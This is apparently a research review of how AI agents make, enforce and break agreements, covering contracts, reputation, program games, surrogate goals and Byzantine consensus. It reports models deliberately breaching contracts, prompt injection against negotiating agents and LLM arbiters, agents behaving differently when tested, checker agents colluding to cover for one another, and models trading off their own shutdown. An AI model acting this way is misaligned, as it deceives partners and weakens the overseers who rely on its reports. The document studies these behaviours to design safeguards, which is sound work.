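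The judge made only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, so it wasn't the main problem with the natural-language contracts. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both kinds of trading contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, and the agents had to arrange the rest during play. Agents with a natural-language contract proposed 1.4 further arrangements per game, compared with 3.0 under the coded contract, and usually cited the existing contract as their reason for not trading. Both agents finished in 46% of the games with a natural-language contract, compared with 61% of those with no contract. Each of the six models played only against a copy of itself, and all six are now old, so newer models may avoid this mistake.

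The game also suits code unusually well, because software has access to every chip and square. A program can check whether the bakery's payment arrived, but it needs a sensor or an inspector to report whether the flour was damp. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about smart contracts, which are agreements that run as programs on a blockchain. A plain-language term such as "fit for baking" can cover events that nobody foresaw, but somebody has to interpret it. A sensible flour contract might put prices, quantities and dates in code and leave quality to a judge.

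### Performance, breach and renegotiation

To measure breaches in the catering test, Sajja and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol 180 prepared contracts. The partners were programs, some of which kept their side as long as the model did. With those partners, the highest breach rate was GPT-5.6 Sol's as a customer, at 90% of games. It typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. This earned it 366 on average, about 6% more than the 344 earned by a program that tried to comply.

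Making the contracts easier to satisfy didn't reduce these breaches, so difficulty doesn't explain them. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, 94% of customers' breaches were deliberate, compared with 56% of suppliers'.

*Escrow* would remove the customer's temptation to skip the last payment. The customer deposits the money with a third party, which releases it on delivery. Chan and colleagues explain that the safeguard should sit outside the agent because, if an owner's commitment exists only in the agent's training, the owner can escape it by shutting the agent down.

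Some breaches call for renegotiation more than a penalty. A Claude Opus 5 supplier stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, and the experiment didn't allow renegotiation. Suppose the mill has promised flour at 12 a sack, its cost rises from 10 to 15, and a sack is worth 18 to the bakery. The mill loses 3 on every sack it delivers, but if it stops delivering, the bakery loses its gain of 6 a sack. At a new price of 16, the mill would gain 1 and the bakery 2, which is better for both than no flour. But a mill that can reopen the price whenever it likes may invent a cost increase once the bakery depends on it. The contract therefore needs to specify what justifies renegotiation, what proof the mill must provide, and how either side can leave if they don't agree.

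### Making a record stick

Telling the models that they would deal with the same partner again was one of the most effective ways to reduce breaches. That incentive depends on an agent's bad record staying with it, but an owner can escape the record by restarting the agent under a new name. A good record can also mislead, because an owner can change an agent's instructions without changing its name.

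Suppose everyone in the delivery game gives to any agent with no record of cheating. An honest agent gets 2 a week, while one that keeps its slot every week and takes a new name each time gets 3. Cheating is no longer worthwhile if each new name costs more than 1, perhaps as a deposit that a cheat forfeits. Other agents could also distrust every newcomer, but that would penalize honest newcomers too. If agents are easy to copy, one owner can also use the copies to cast extra votes.

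Chan and colleagues propose several ways to tie a record to a particular party or agent. *Identity binding* verifies a person or company and links it to an agent, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. The name needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when somebody has a legal claim. An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of an agent and can link it to any helpers it creates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends IDs that distinguish otherwise identical copies. It adds that the principals should decide in advance who is accountable for what, because there may be no single decisive culprit to find afterwards.

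*Certificates* make claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval. Issuers need a way to revoke them, since an agent's instructions may change after it is certified. A partner should check that the certificate is still valid when signing a contract with the agent, and a long contract should say what happens if the issuer withdraws the certificate partway through. Certificates are also only as reliable as their issuers. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than those without one.

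Attaching the record to the agent may not be enough, because the agent may not protect it. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) placed three models in a simulation where each agent earned credits to pay its running costs and shut down if it ran out. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted shutdown to give 10,000 credits to another agent described as its "continuation", but almost never did so when an otherwise identical description called the other agent a "fork". Telling the models that future partners would see their choices made GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 more generous with credits, but had little effect on Claude Fable 5.1, which was already generous to nearly everyone.

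Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can alter such behaviour, so the results may not carry over to real trades. That instability is a reason to hold the principal liable, because a damages claim costs the bakery money whether or not its agent regards tomorrow's copy as itself.

### Settling a dispute

Suppose the bakery's agent refuses to pay because twenty sacks arrived damp, and the mill's agent replies that they left dry. A procedure for settling this dispute has to specify four things.

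**Evidence.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends logging each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. These logs can show what the agents promised and when the lorry left, but not the condition of the flour, so the contract should name someone to inspect the flour. It should also name who keeps the logs, since either firm could edit logs it kept itself.

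The parties have to choose an arbiter, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, before a dispute arises. A language model is fast and cheap, but one of the parties may have hidden instructions to it in the messages it has to read. Such prompt injection already worked against opponents in the MIT negotiation contest.

Some agent actions can be undone. A bank can reverse a payment, and researchers have built software that returns an agent's digital workspace to an earlier saved state. Chan and colleagues suggest that two parties could agree to let a neutral third party cancel their deal if one agent has hijacked the other. Other actions can't be reversed, so some cases need compensation instead. Easy reversals may also lead owners to supervise their agents less carefully, because somebody else will undo the mistakes.

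**Appeal.** At the error rate of the judge in the board game, a million approvals would include about 2,600 mistakes. A model could make the first decision and a person could hear appeals above a certain value, while an escrow service holds the money. The process also needs a deadline, because otherwise the richer party can outlast the other by waiting.

These parts exist separately, but neither 2026 study tested them together. Sajja and colleagues leave arbitration and renegotiation to future work. ARIA, the British agency that co-funded the June 2026 call, also runs Scaling Trust, a programme that aims to let agents securely negotiate, coordinate and verify one another's claims on people's behalf.

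### Are courts and banks enough?

A sceptic could argue that none of this needs new systems, because the agent is a tool and the firm using it can be the party to the contract. Banks already check who their customers are, card companies handle disputed payments, and escrow services hold deposits. Chan and colleagues concede much of this, saying that smart contracts need no special changes for agents and that people using an online service through an agent are usually identifiable from their accounts.

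They reply that existing systems leave gaps when agents deal directly with each other. An account login works for only one service, and it doesn't link an agent's behaviour across several partners or link a helper to the agent that created it. Some services know their users only by a pseudonym. If hijacked agents become common, demand for reversals could also far exceed what current procedures can handle.

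The sceptic is right about the bakery and the mill, which know each other and can sue. The reply is much stronger when two strangers' agents make a hundred deals a day worth a few pence each, because no court will hear a claim that small. Even for those deals, the most urgent need is a reliable way to link each agent to its principal, since otherwise there is nobody to pay damages. But making that link compulsory everywhere would harm some people, including whistleblowers who have good reason to act anonymously.

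## Commitments conditional on the other agent's code, and the danger of threats

Every contract in the previous section needs an outsider to enforce it. Agents that can read one another's code may not need an enforcer, because a program can make its action depend on what the other program will do.

### Programs that read each other

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text as input and picks its player's action. Suppose the bakery and the hotel play the delivery game this way, and both submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, give. Otherwise, keep."

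Both programs give, so each firm gets 2. If the bakery submits any other program, the texts no longer match, the hotel's program keeps, and the bakery gets at most 1. Neither firm gains by changing only its own program, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this term in 2004, although *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program back to the 1980s. The firms still need a guarantee that each runs the program it shows, but nobody has to judge a breach or collect a fine. As with the mechanisms compared earlier, always keeping is also an equilibrium.

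The matching test is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing a comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does, is enough to make the other program defect. The bakery and the hotel would have to submit exactly the same text. They could add a list of other acceptable texts, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

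### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot gives if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other program will give to it, and otherwise keeps. If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never gives to a program that keeps.

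When two FairBots meet, each gives only if it can prove that the other gives, so it seems just as consistent for both to keep as for both to give. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, determines what they do. Suppose a system of arithmetic can prove that if a particular statement is provable, then it is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

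Let A be the statement "the bakery's FairBot gives" and B the statement "the hotel's FairBot gives". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If A is provable, the hotel's FairBot finds the proof and gives, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. The system can prove step 3 just by examining the two programs.
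5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B". Both programs find the proof, and both give.

The argument depends only on what the programs do, so two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but the logician Andrew Critch extended the theorem to searches with a limit on proof length. Two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

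The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. Suppose a program gives *unless* it can prove that the other keeps. Two copies of it both keep, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot, because the argument above works equally well with "give" and "keep" exchanged. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, FairBot keeps and the other program gives. Exchanging the two words turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions, and FairBot never gives to a program that keeps.

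FairBot also gives to a program that gives to everybody, which earns its owner 2 when keeping would have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues regarded this as a defect and designed PrudentBot, which gives only if it can also prove that the other program would keep when facing one that always keeps. PrudentBot gives to FairBot and to copies of itself, but keeps when facing a program that always gives. Keeping in that case earns its owner more but lowers the two firms' total from 4 to 3.

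Proof search is far too slow to use, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what each pair of programs would do by proving theorems about them. Their computer-checked proofs total about 159,000 lines, most of them written by Claude models.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run a copy of its opponent to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows for such cases by assigning a default action, such as defecting, to a program that never halts.

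Caspar Oesterheld published a fix in 2019. With a small probability *e*, the program gives without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's move. Suppose both firms use it with *e* = 0.05. The bakery's program usually simulates the hotel's, which usually simulates the bakery's, and so on, but each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain. The chain therefore contains 1/*e* = 20 program runs on average, counting the original. The last program in the chain gives, and each program above it copies that move, so both firms always give.

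A hotel that always keeps would average 1.1, because it gets 3 in the 5% of cases in which the bakery's program gives blindly and 1 otherwise. It would get 2 by giving. In the delivery game, giving remains the best reply as long as *e* is below one half. But the bakery would average only 0.95 against a hotel that always keeps, whereas it would get 1 with FairBot.

### What carries over to neural networks

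A language model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why the model will cooperate or defect. Proving how it will behave in a negotiation is therefore not possible for now. Checking whether two agents have identical text is easy but not very useful, since agents for different owners will have different instructions even if they run on the same model. Simulation suits language models best, because you can run a model without understanding it. However, companies rarely share their models' weights, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it.

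Suppose each firm can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the firm wants. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the only outcomes programs can then sustain in equilibrium, without randomising, are the equilibria of the original game. In the delivery game, this means both firms keep. For example, if the hotel knows the bakery's agent only from a hundred test conversations, the bakery can submit an agent that gives whenever a conversation resembles a test but keeps on the actual night.

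Partial information about another agent can be enough for cooperation if it is hard to fake. The researchers gave eight simple programs an imperfect signal of which program they were facing, and measured how much of the uncertainty the signal removed. A program gave to its opponent if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it would want to give to. When programs required 50% confidence, full cooperation became possible once a signal based on behaviour removed 14% of the uncertainty. At 80% confidence the threshold was 48%, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Above each threshold, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. Each program faced only seven kinds of rival and one copy of itself, so we can infer little about real agents from these percentages. The researchers also had in mind an unwelcome kind of cooperation, in which AI systems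 assigned to check one another cover up for one another instead.

Another way to deal with unreadable weights is to have the model write a short program that plays for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could understand such programs. They showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' descriptive class names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models would probably do better. But the programs came from a public library, and nobody had written them to mislead a reader, as a dishonest trading partner might.

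The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and revise them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous version. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of natural selection among the three types, the plain payoff-maximisers took over in a coin-collecting game. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix.

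This is weak evidence that reading code produced the cooperation. Each program played for ten rounds, so it could also reward and punish its opponent's moves without reading any code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and much less in later ones, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, settling on variants of tit for tat.

### The power to commit is also the power to threaten

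An agent that can commit to giving if the other gives can also make much harsher offers. Suppose the bakery submits a program that gives with probability 0.6 if the hotel's program always gives, and otherwise keeps. If the hotel accepts, it averages 1.2 and the bakery averages 2.4. If the hotel refuses, it gets at most 1, so it does better by accepting. But the hotel could have made the same demand of the bakery.

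When both sides make conflicting demands, both can lose. Suppose the mill offers the two firms a joint delivery on Monday, Wednesday or Friday. Monday is worth 3 to the bakery and 1 to the hotel, Friday is worth 1 to the bakery and 3 to the hotel, and Wednesday is worth 1 to each. If their programs name different days, neither firm gets anything. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses these payoffs for two AI assistants arranging a meeting.

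The bakery is considering a program that always names Monday. The bakery thinks the hotel may have submitted a program that names Friday but gives way to anyone who always names Monday. If the probability of this is *q*, insisting on Monday is worth 3*q* to the bakery, while accepting Friday is worth 1 for certain, so insisting is better if *q* is above one third. The hotel can reason the same way about Friday. If both firms are that optimistic, the bakery's program always names Monday and the hotel's always names Friday. Neither program uses its access to the other's code, and both firms get 0.

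If the hotel could see the bakery's program before writing its own, it would accept Monday. Each firm therefore wants to commit first. Clifton calls attention to such *commitment races*, in which AI systems or their owners hurry to commit to threats before anyone has worked out whether doing so is wise. Greater transparency could help or hurt. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device while it is still being built. But a driver has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. Clifton also notes that the law usually doesn't let people arrange their own punishment for failing to carry out a threat, so societies already restrict some commitments.

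### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* may make threats less harmful without stopping them. It is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that threats will be aimed at something the owner doesn't care about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market. The owner tells the agent to mind the rival burning $100 exactly as much as it minds the advertisements, so the rival can threaten to burn the money instead.

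Suppose leaving the market would cost the business $300, the advertisements would cost it $500, and its agent gives in to 60% of threats. Each threat then costs the business an average of 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 500 = $380. If the rival threatens to burn money instead, the business loses nothing when its agent refuses, so the average falls to $180. The rival is no worse off, because the business still leaves the market 60% of the time and the rival still spends $100 the rest of the time. An agent that never gave in would leave the rival worse off, so the rival would have a reason to resist its use.

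The researchers tested whether language models could behave this way in 101 invented scenarios. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked best, and a three-step procedure worked almost as well. The first call to the model detects a surrogate threat, the second rewrites it as the ordinary threat it stands for, and the third responds to the rewritten version. The input to the third call doesn't show that the real threat was harmless, so it gives the model no reason to resist more than usual. The procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained model. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, but the procedure doesn't depend on a particular model.

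### Improvements that are safe whatever would have happened

Surrogate goals are one example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. The principals give their agents new instructions that leave every principal at least as well off as the original game would have, whatever its outcome, so nobody has to predict that outcome.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) analyzes a version of Chicken that could describe two firms, a bakery and a hotel, sharing a warehouse. Each firm can insist on the better half or yield. The hotel can also move out, which is worth 8 to the bakery and 0 to the hotel. By default it would never do so, because yielding is always better for it.

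Tossing a coin for the better half would give each firm an average of 3, but if each expects the other to yield, both will refuse the toss because each expects 5. Instead, they sign a binding agreement that determines what happens after each agent privately writes "insist" or "yield" on a slip of paper. The table gives the bakery's payoff first.

| What the slips say | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the firms do |
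|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Clash with probability 5/12, otherwise both yield |
| Bakery insists, hotel yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Hotel moves out, bakery pays it 3 |
| Bakery yields, hotel insists | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Hotel moves out, bakery pays it 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Hotel moves out, bakery pays it 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This halves the differences between each firm's payoffs but keeps their proportions, so an agent that would have insisted in the original game has just as much reason to write "insist" now. If the agents play both games alike, no firm is worse off in any row, and a firm that expected to win the better half still gets its 5.

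If the hotel couldn't move out, every outcome except a clash would already give the firms the highest possible total, 6, but they could still gain by bringing in an outsider. They could sell the outsider the right to a payment of 24 if both slips say "insist". In that case the firms would avoid the clash, which saves them 24, and pay that amount to the outsider, so each would still end up with −9. If each agent insists one time in six, both insist one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the firms split the price. But the outsider profits when both agents insist, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld have to assume that the outsider can't influence the agents.

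### Are the improvements really safe?

A surrogate goal works only if the rival believes in it. The owner is tempted to cheat, because the owner loses nothing by refusing a threat to burn money. If the rival suspects that the agent secretly ignores such threats, it will go back to threatening advertisements. The experiments show that an agent can behave consistently, but not that a rival could verify this. The three-step procedure may be easier to verify, because the ordinary software that connects the steps is readable even though the model isn't. The rival would still need proof that the agent actually runs this software.

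Even a rival that believes the agent has the surrogate goal has no reason to threaten that goal instead of the original one, because both threats work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. But a rival that hasn't noticed the surrogate goal will then meet more resistance, and may carry out real threats more often.

Surrogate goals could also encourage threats. A rival that runs negative advertisements might face a lawsuit or retaliation, while one that burns its own money probably wouldn't. If this lowers the risk of making threats, there will be more of them. With the figures above, the business would be worse off if it received more than about 2.1 times as many threats. Carrying out the surrogate threat therefore has to cost the rival as much as carrying out the original, including the legal risk.

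A similar problem affects agreements that only soften the worst outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that *renegotiate*. Each program works out what would happen by default. If the result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they switch to it. In the delivery example, firms that clash over Monday and Friday could switch to Wednesday, which gives each firm 1 instead of 0. The researchers proved that a firm can always choose a program of this kind without expecting to do worse, provided that the other side won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

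That proof compares one firm's options while holding its beliefs about the other firm's program fixed. If renegotiation became standard, firms might choose different defaults. For the bakery, insisting on Monday would be worth 3 if the hotel gives way and 1 if it doesn't, while accepting Friday would still be worth 1. Insisting could no longer leave a firm worse off than accepting, so both firms would insist and always end up with Wednesday. A bakery whose rival would have given way without renegotiation would then get 1 instead of 3. The warehouse agreement avoids this because it changes all the payoffs in proportion, not just the payoff from a clash.

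The parties also have to agree on which improvement to adopt. In the warehouse, another safe agreement would give the bakery 2 more than its original payoff in every row and leave the hotel's payoffs unchanged, and a third would do the reverse. The firms could choose using one of the bargaining rules described earlier, but they may also disagree about the rule. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but also harder to agree on, since payments can shift the gains from one side to the other. Methods that change the agents' goals, as surrogate goals do, tended to leave less to disagree about.

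DiGiovanni and colleagues gave a partial answer by proving that, under similar assumptions, a firm loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate at least to the point where each side gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. In the delivery example that payoff is 1 each, so the firms can count on Wednesday without first agreeing on what is fair. They also proved that nothing better is guaranteed, even though Monday and Friday would each give the firms a total of 4 and Wednesday gives them 2.

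## Consensus: reaching one decision when some members are faulty

The firms in the previous section wanted different delivery days, so they had to bargain. If neither firm had a preference, they wouldn't need to bargain, but their agents would still have to write the same day in their calendars. This is the problem of consensus, which computer scientists have studied since around 1980 because databases and other systems that run on several machines depend on it.

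*The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Rochester, gives three conditions for consensus in a group where every member proposes a value and some members may be faulty.

- **Agreement:** all the members that work correctly decide on the same value.
- **Validity:** at least one of those members proposed that value.
- **Termination:** every correct member decides in a finite time.

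Any two of agreement, validity and termination are easy to meet without the third. Agents that always choose "noon" will agree and finish, but the choice is invalid if nobody proposed noon. Agents that each keep their own proposal will finish with valid values, but they will disagree if their proposals differ. Agents that never decide satisfy agreement and validity but not termination.

Termination is a form of *liveness*, the property that a group eventually reaches a decision instead of stalling. A stall is often less dangerous than a hidden disagreement, because the firms can see that nothing has happened and call each other. If their calendars show different times, they may not find out until the lorry arrives at a locked gate.

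In consensus, unlike bargaining, members have no stake in which value the group chooses, but it can be easy to give them one. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), researchers told each agent which model family it belonged to and had the agents elect a leader. Some agents then campaigned for their own family. One appealed to another as "a fellow Gpt agent" and switched its vote to a GPT candidate. The researchers had given at least one agent a false label, telling a Qwen agent that it was a Gemma.

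### Why three agents cannot cope with one traitor

A *Byzantine* agent may behave arbitrarily, for example by telling different members different things. The name comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) about generals camped around a city who must all attack or all retreat, although some may be traitors.

Suppose the mill's agent announces a delivery time to the bakery and the hotel, and at most one of the three agents is faulty. If the mill's agent works properly, any buyer's agent that also works must write down the announced time. If the mill's agent is faulty, the two buyers must still write down the same time as each other. The buyers compare notes, and the bakery could find itself in either of these situations:

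| Faulty agent | Mill tells the bakery | Mill tells the hotel | Hotel tells the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | "Nine" | "Nine" | "The mill told me ten" |
| Mill | "Nine" | "Ten" | "The mill told me ten" |

The bakery hears the same messages in both cases. It must write down nine in the first case, because the mill is working properly, so it must also write down nine in the second. But in the second case the hotel has heard "ten" from the mill and "nine" from the bakery. By the same reasoning, the hotel must write down ten, so the two buyers disagree. More rounds of messages don't help, because a faulty agent can keep its later messages consistent with its earlier ones.

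In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that three processors cannot tolerate a fault in one of them, although engineers had generally assumed they could.

Adding a fourth agent, say the haulier's, solves the problem. The mill sends its time to the other three, each of which passes on the time it received to the other two and then takes the median of its three reports. If the mill says nine and the hotel lies, the bakery has two nines and one false report, so the median is nine. If the mill is faulty and sends nine, ten and eleven, the other three all end up with the same three reports and write down ten.

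In general, a group of *N* members can tolerate *B* Byzantine ones only if *N* is at least 3*B* + 1. For example, six members can't tolerate two traitors. If they could, three firms could each run two of the six agents and tolerate one treacherous firm, since it would control only two agents. But three members can't tolerate one traitor. Lamport and colleagues also showed that approximate agreement, such as getting everyone to choose times within ten minutes of each other, needs just as many members.

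Tolerating more traitors also takes more communication. Agents need at least *B* + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate *B* traitors, as Anand and Pappas (2026) note in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. With the 1982 procedure, one announcement takes 9 messages for four agents to tolerate one traitor, and 156 for seven agents to tolerate two.

These limits assume that every member can message every other directly, that messages arrive within a known time, and that a recipient knows who sent a message but can't prove it to anyone else. Digital signatures provide that proof. If the mill has to sign its announcements, the hotel needs a signed "ten" to claim that the mill said ten. If the mill signed two different times, the buyers can show each other the messages, see that the mill is faulty, and both write down a default time chosen in advance.

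With signatures, three agents can tolerate one traitor. Lamport and colleagues proved that the honest members can all treat one sender's announcement the same way, however many traitors there are. If the members combine everyone's reports by majority vote, the honest ones have to outnumber the traitors, so a group with *B* traitors needs 2*B* + 1 members. Lamport gives this number in a note on the paper by Pease and colleagues.

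### Why one slow agent can hold up everyone

If there is no limit on how long a message can take, the other agents can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic procedure can then guarantee a decision if even one agent might crash. This holds even if no agent lies and every message eventually arrives.

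The proof begins with a group whose members all propose nine, and so must decide on nine. The proposals are then changed to ten, one agent at a time. When all propose ten, the group must decide on ten, so at some step changing a single agent's proposal must change which outcomes are possible. If that agent is silent from the start, the others can't know which value it would have proposed, so they reach the same decision either way. Therefore, in at least one starting position, both outcomes are possible, depending on which messages arrive first. The rest of the proof shows that well-timed delays can keep both outcomes possible for ever.

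Fischer and colleagues stressed that this doesn't make consensus impossible in practice. Only an extraordinarily unlucky pattern of delays prevents a decision, and a procedure that makes some choices at random can finish with probability 1. Real systems also use time limits. These are hard to set for language-model agents, because one reply may take seconds and another many minutes. A short limit excludes agents that are still working on a reply, while a long one lets a single crashed agent delay everyone.

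### Averaging and trimming

When the value is a number, agents can approach agreement gradually. In each round, every agent replaces its number with an average of that number and the ones it receives. An average can't fall outside the range of the numbers averaged, so the overall range never widens. In a suitably connected network, the numbers converge.

When agents seek consensus by averaging their values, one member that never changes its value can pull all the others to it. Suppose four agents are choosing the size of a joint flour order. Three start at 22 sacks, and the fourth says 50 in every round. If the first three move to the group's average each round, they go to (3 × 22 + 50)/4 = 29, then to 34.25, and reach 48.4 after ten rounds. Their gap from 50 shrinks by a quarter each round, so they converge to 50. In a group of 100 with one such member, the gap would shrink by only 1% a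 round, but the others would still converge to 50.

A *trimming filter* prevents this. Each agent sorts the reports, drops the *B* lowest and the *B* highest, and uses the rest. Suppose up to two agents may be Byzantine, so *B* is 2, and the reports are 0, 20, 22, 23, 25, 27 and 50. The filter drops 0, 20, 27 and 50 and keeps 22, 23 and 25, which average 23.3.

The filter may discard honest reports, as it probably did here, but the numbers it keeps always fall within the range of the honest ones. If it kept a number higher than every honest report, that number and the two dropped from above it would all have come from faulty members, but there are at most two faulty members.

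The filter also works if the liars tell different agents different things. Suppose the honest reports are 20, 22, 23, 25 and 27. An agent that hears two zeros from the liars keeps 20, 22 and 23 and moves to 21.7. An agent that hears two fifties keeps 23, 25 and 27 and moves to 25. The honest agents were up to 7 apart and are now at most 3.3 apart. They get closer in each later round.

These guarantees apply to programs that take averages, which language models may not do. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's view. An agent that is 60% confident, hears 80% and moves to 70% has averaged. Sometimes the models moved away from the other agent's view instead, which in this example would mean dropping to, say, 50%. No averaging rule allows this.

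Many exchanges also pushed the group's average confidence in one direction. If each exchange moves the average even slightly the same way, the group ends up almost certain, wherever it started. In simulations of 10,000 agents, the pattern of connections between agents explained almost none of the variation in the groups' final confidence. But the agents were judging factual claims, on which a model may already lean one way, so the drift may be smaller when agents choose a delivery time.

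### How language models do at consensus

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one number. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sent its current number and a reason to all the others, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds had voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Consensus counted as valid only if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

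In 600 runs without any traitors, the groups reached valid consensus 41.6% of the time. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. A simple program would have succeeded every time, because every agent sees all the starting numbers and could follow the rule "take the lowest".

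Even with no traitors present, mentioning that there might be some cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, and successful groups took about twice as long.

The researchers then added between one and four real traitors to a group of eight honest agents. Even one greatly reduced the success rate. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result. The stopping rule made it easier for traitors to cause this delay. With four traitors in a group of twelve, the required two thirds was eight votes, so every honest agent had to vote to stop unless a traitor did too. But the traitors had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't use the trick that defeats a group of three.

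#### Adding a trimming filter

Anand and Pappas tested whether the classical filter could help. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and again asked them to agree on a number from 0 to 50. Without a filter, agreement became less common as they added traitors, even when there were few enough traitors for a suitable program to reach agreement. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees that a procedure exists but not that a language model will follow it.

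When software trimmed the reports before the agents saw them, the agreement rate rose to about 100%. The filter also worked when it was set for more traitors than the group contained. When set for six, it raised agreement from 60% to 100% in groups with no traitors, from 30% to 100% with two, and from 20% to 100% with four. Each case had only ten trials, so the true rates could be somewhat lower. Trimming helped even when there were no traitors and so no lies to remove, probably because it left the agents with a few numbers that were already close together.

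However, the attacks were easy to filter out. The researchers had told the traitors to push towards the top or bottom of the range, where trimming removes values, and hadn't told them about the filter. This may also be why the filter kept working when there were too many traitors for any guarantee to hold. A traitor that reported plausible numbers could get past it. The 100% also isn't comparable with Berdoz and colleagues' 41.6%, because Anand and Pappas counted agreement on any number as a success, even if no honest agent had started with it.

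#### Stronger models

Stronger models do much better, at least when no agent is trying to prevent agreement. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) placed 4 to 16 agents in networks where each could message only its neighbours, and asked them all to choose the same value, 0 or 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time, o4-mini 92% and Llama 4 Scout 67%.

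This task was easier than choosing among 51 numbers, and any common answer counted. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 85% of the time in the small networks, but still hardly ever with 100 agents. Across the benchmark's five tasks, some agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbours, and others agreed on one too late to carry it out. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, which usually helped but would be risky with a traitor in the network.

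In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), groups of newer models (GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) all reached consensus, in 9 to 18 rounds. The Gemini group needed 9 rounds when every agent could talk to every other, and 18 when the agents formed a ring. The pattern of connections can affect how quickly a group agrees, even if it has little effect on the outcome. Neither of these tests included traitors, so they don't show whether stronger models would also resist the stalling that defeated Qwen3-14B.

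### Agreeing on plans and texts

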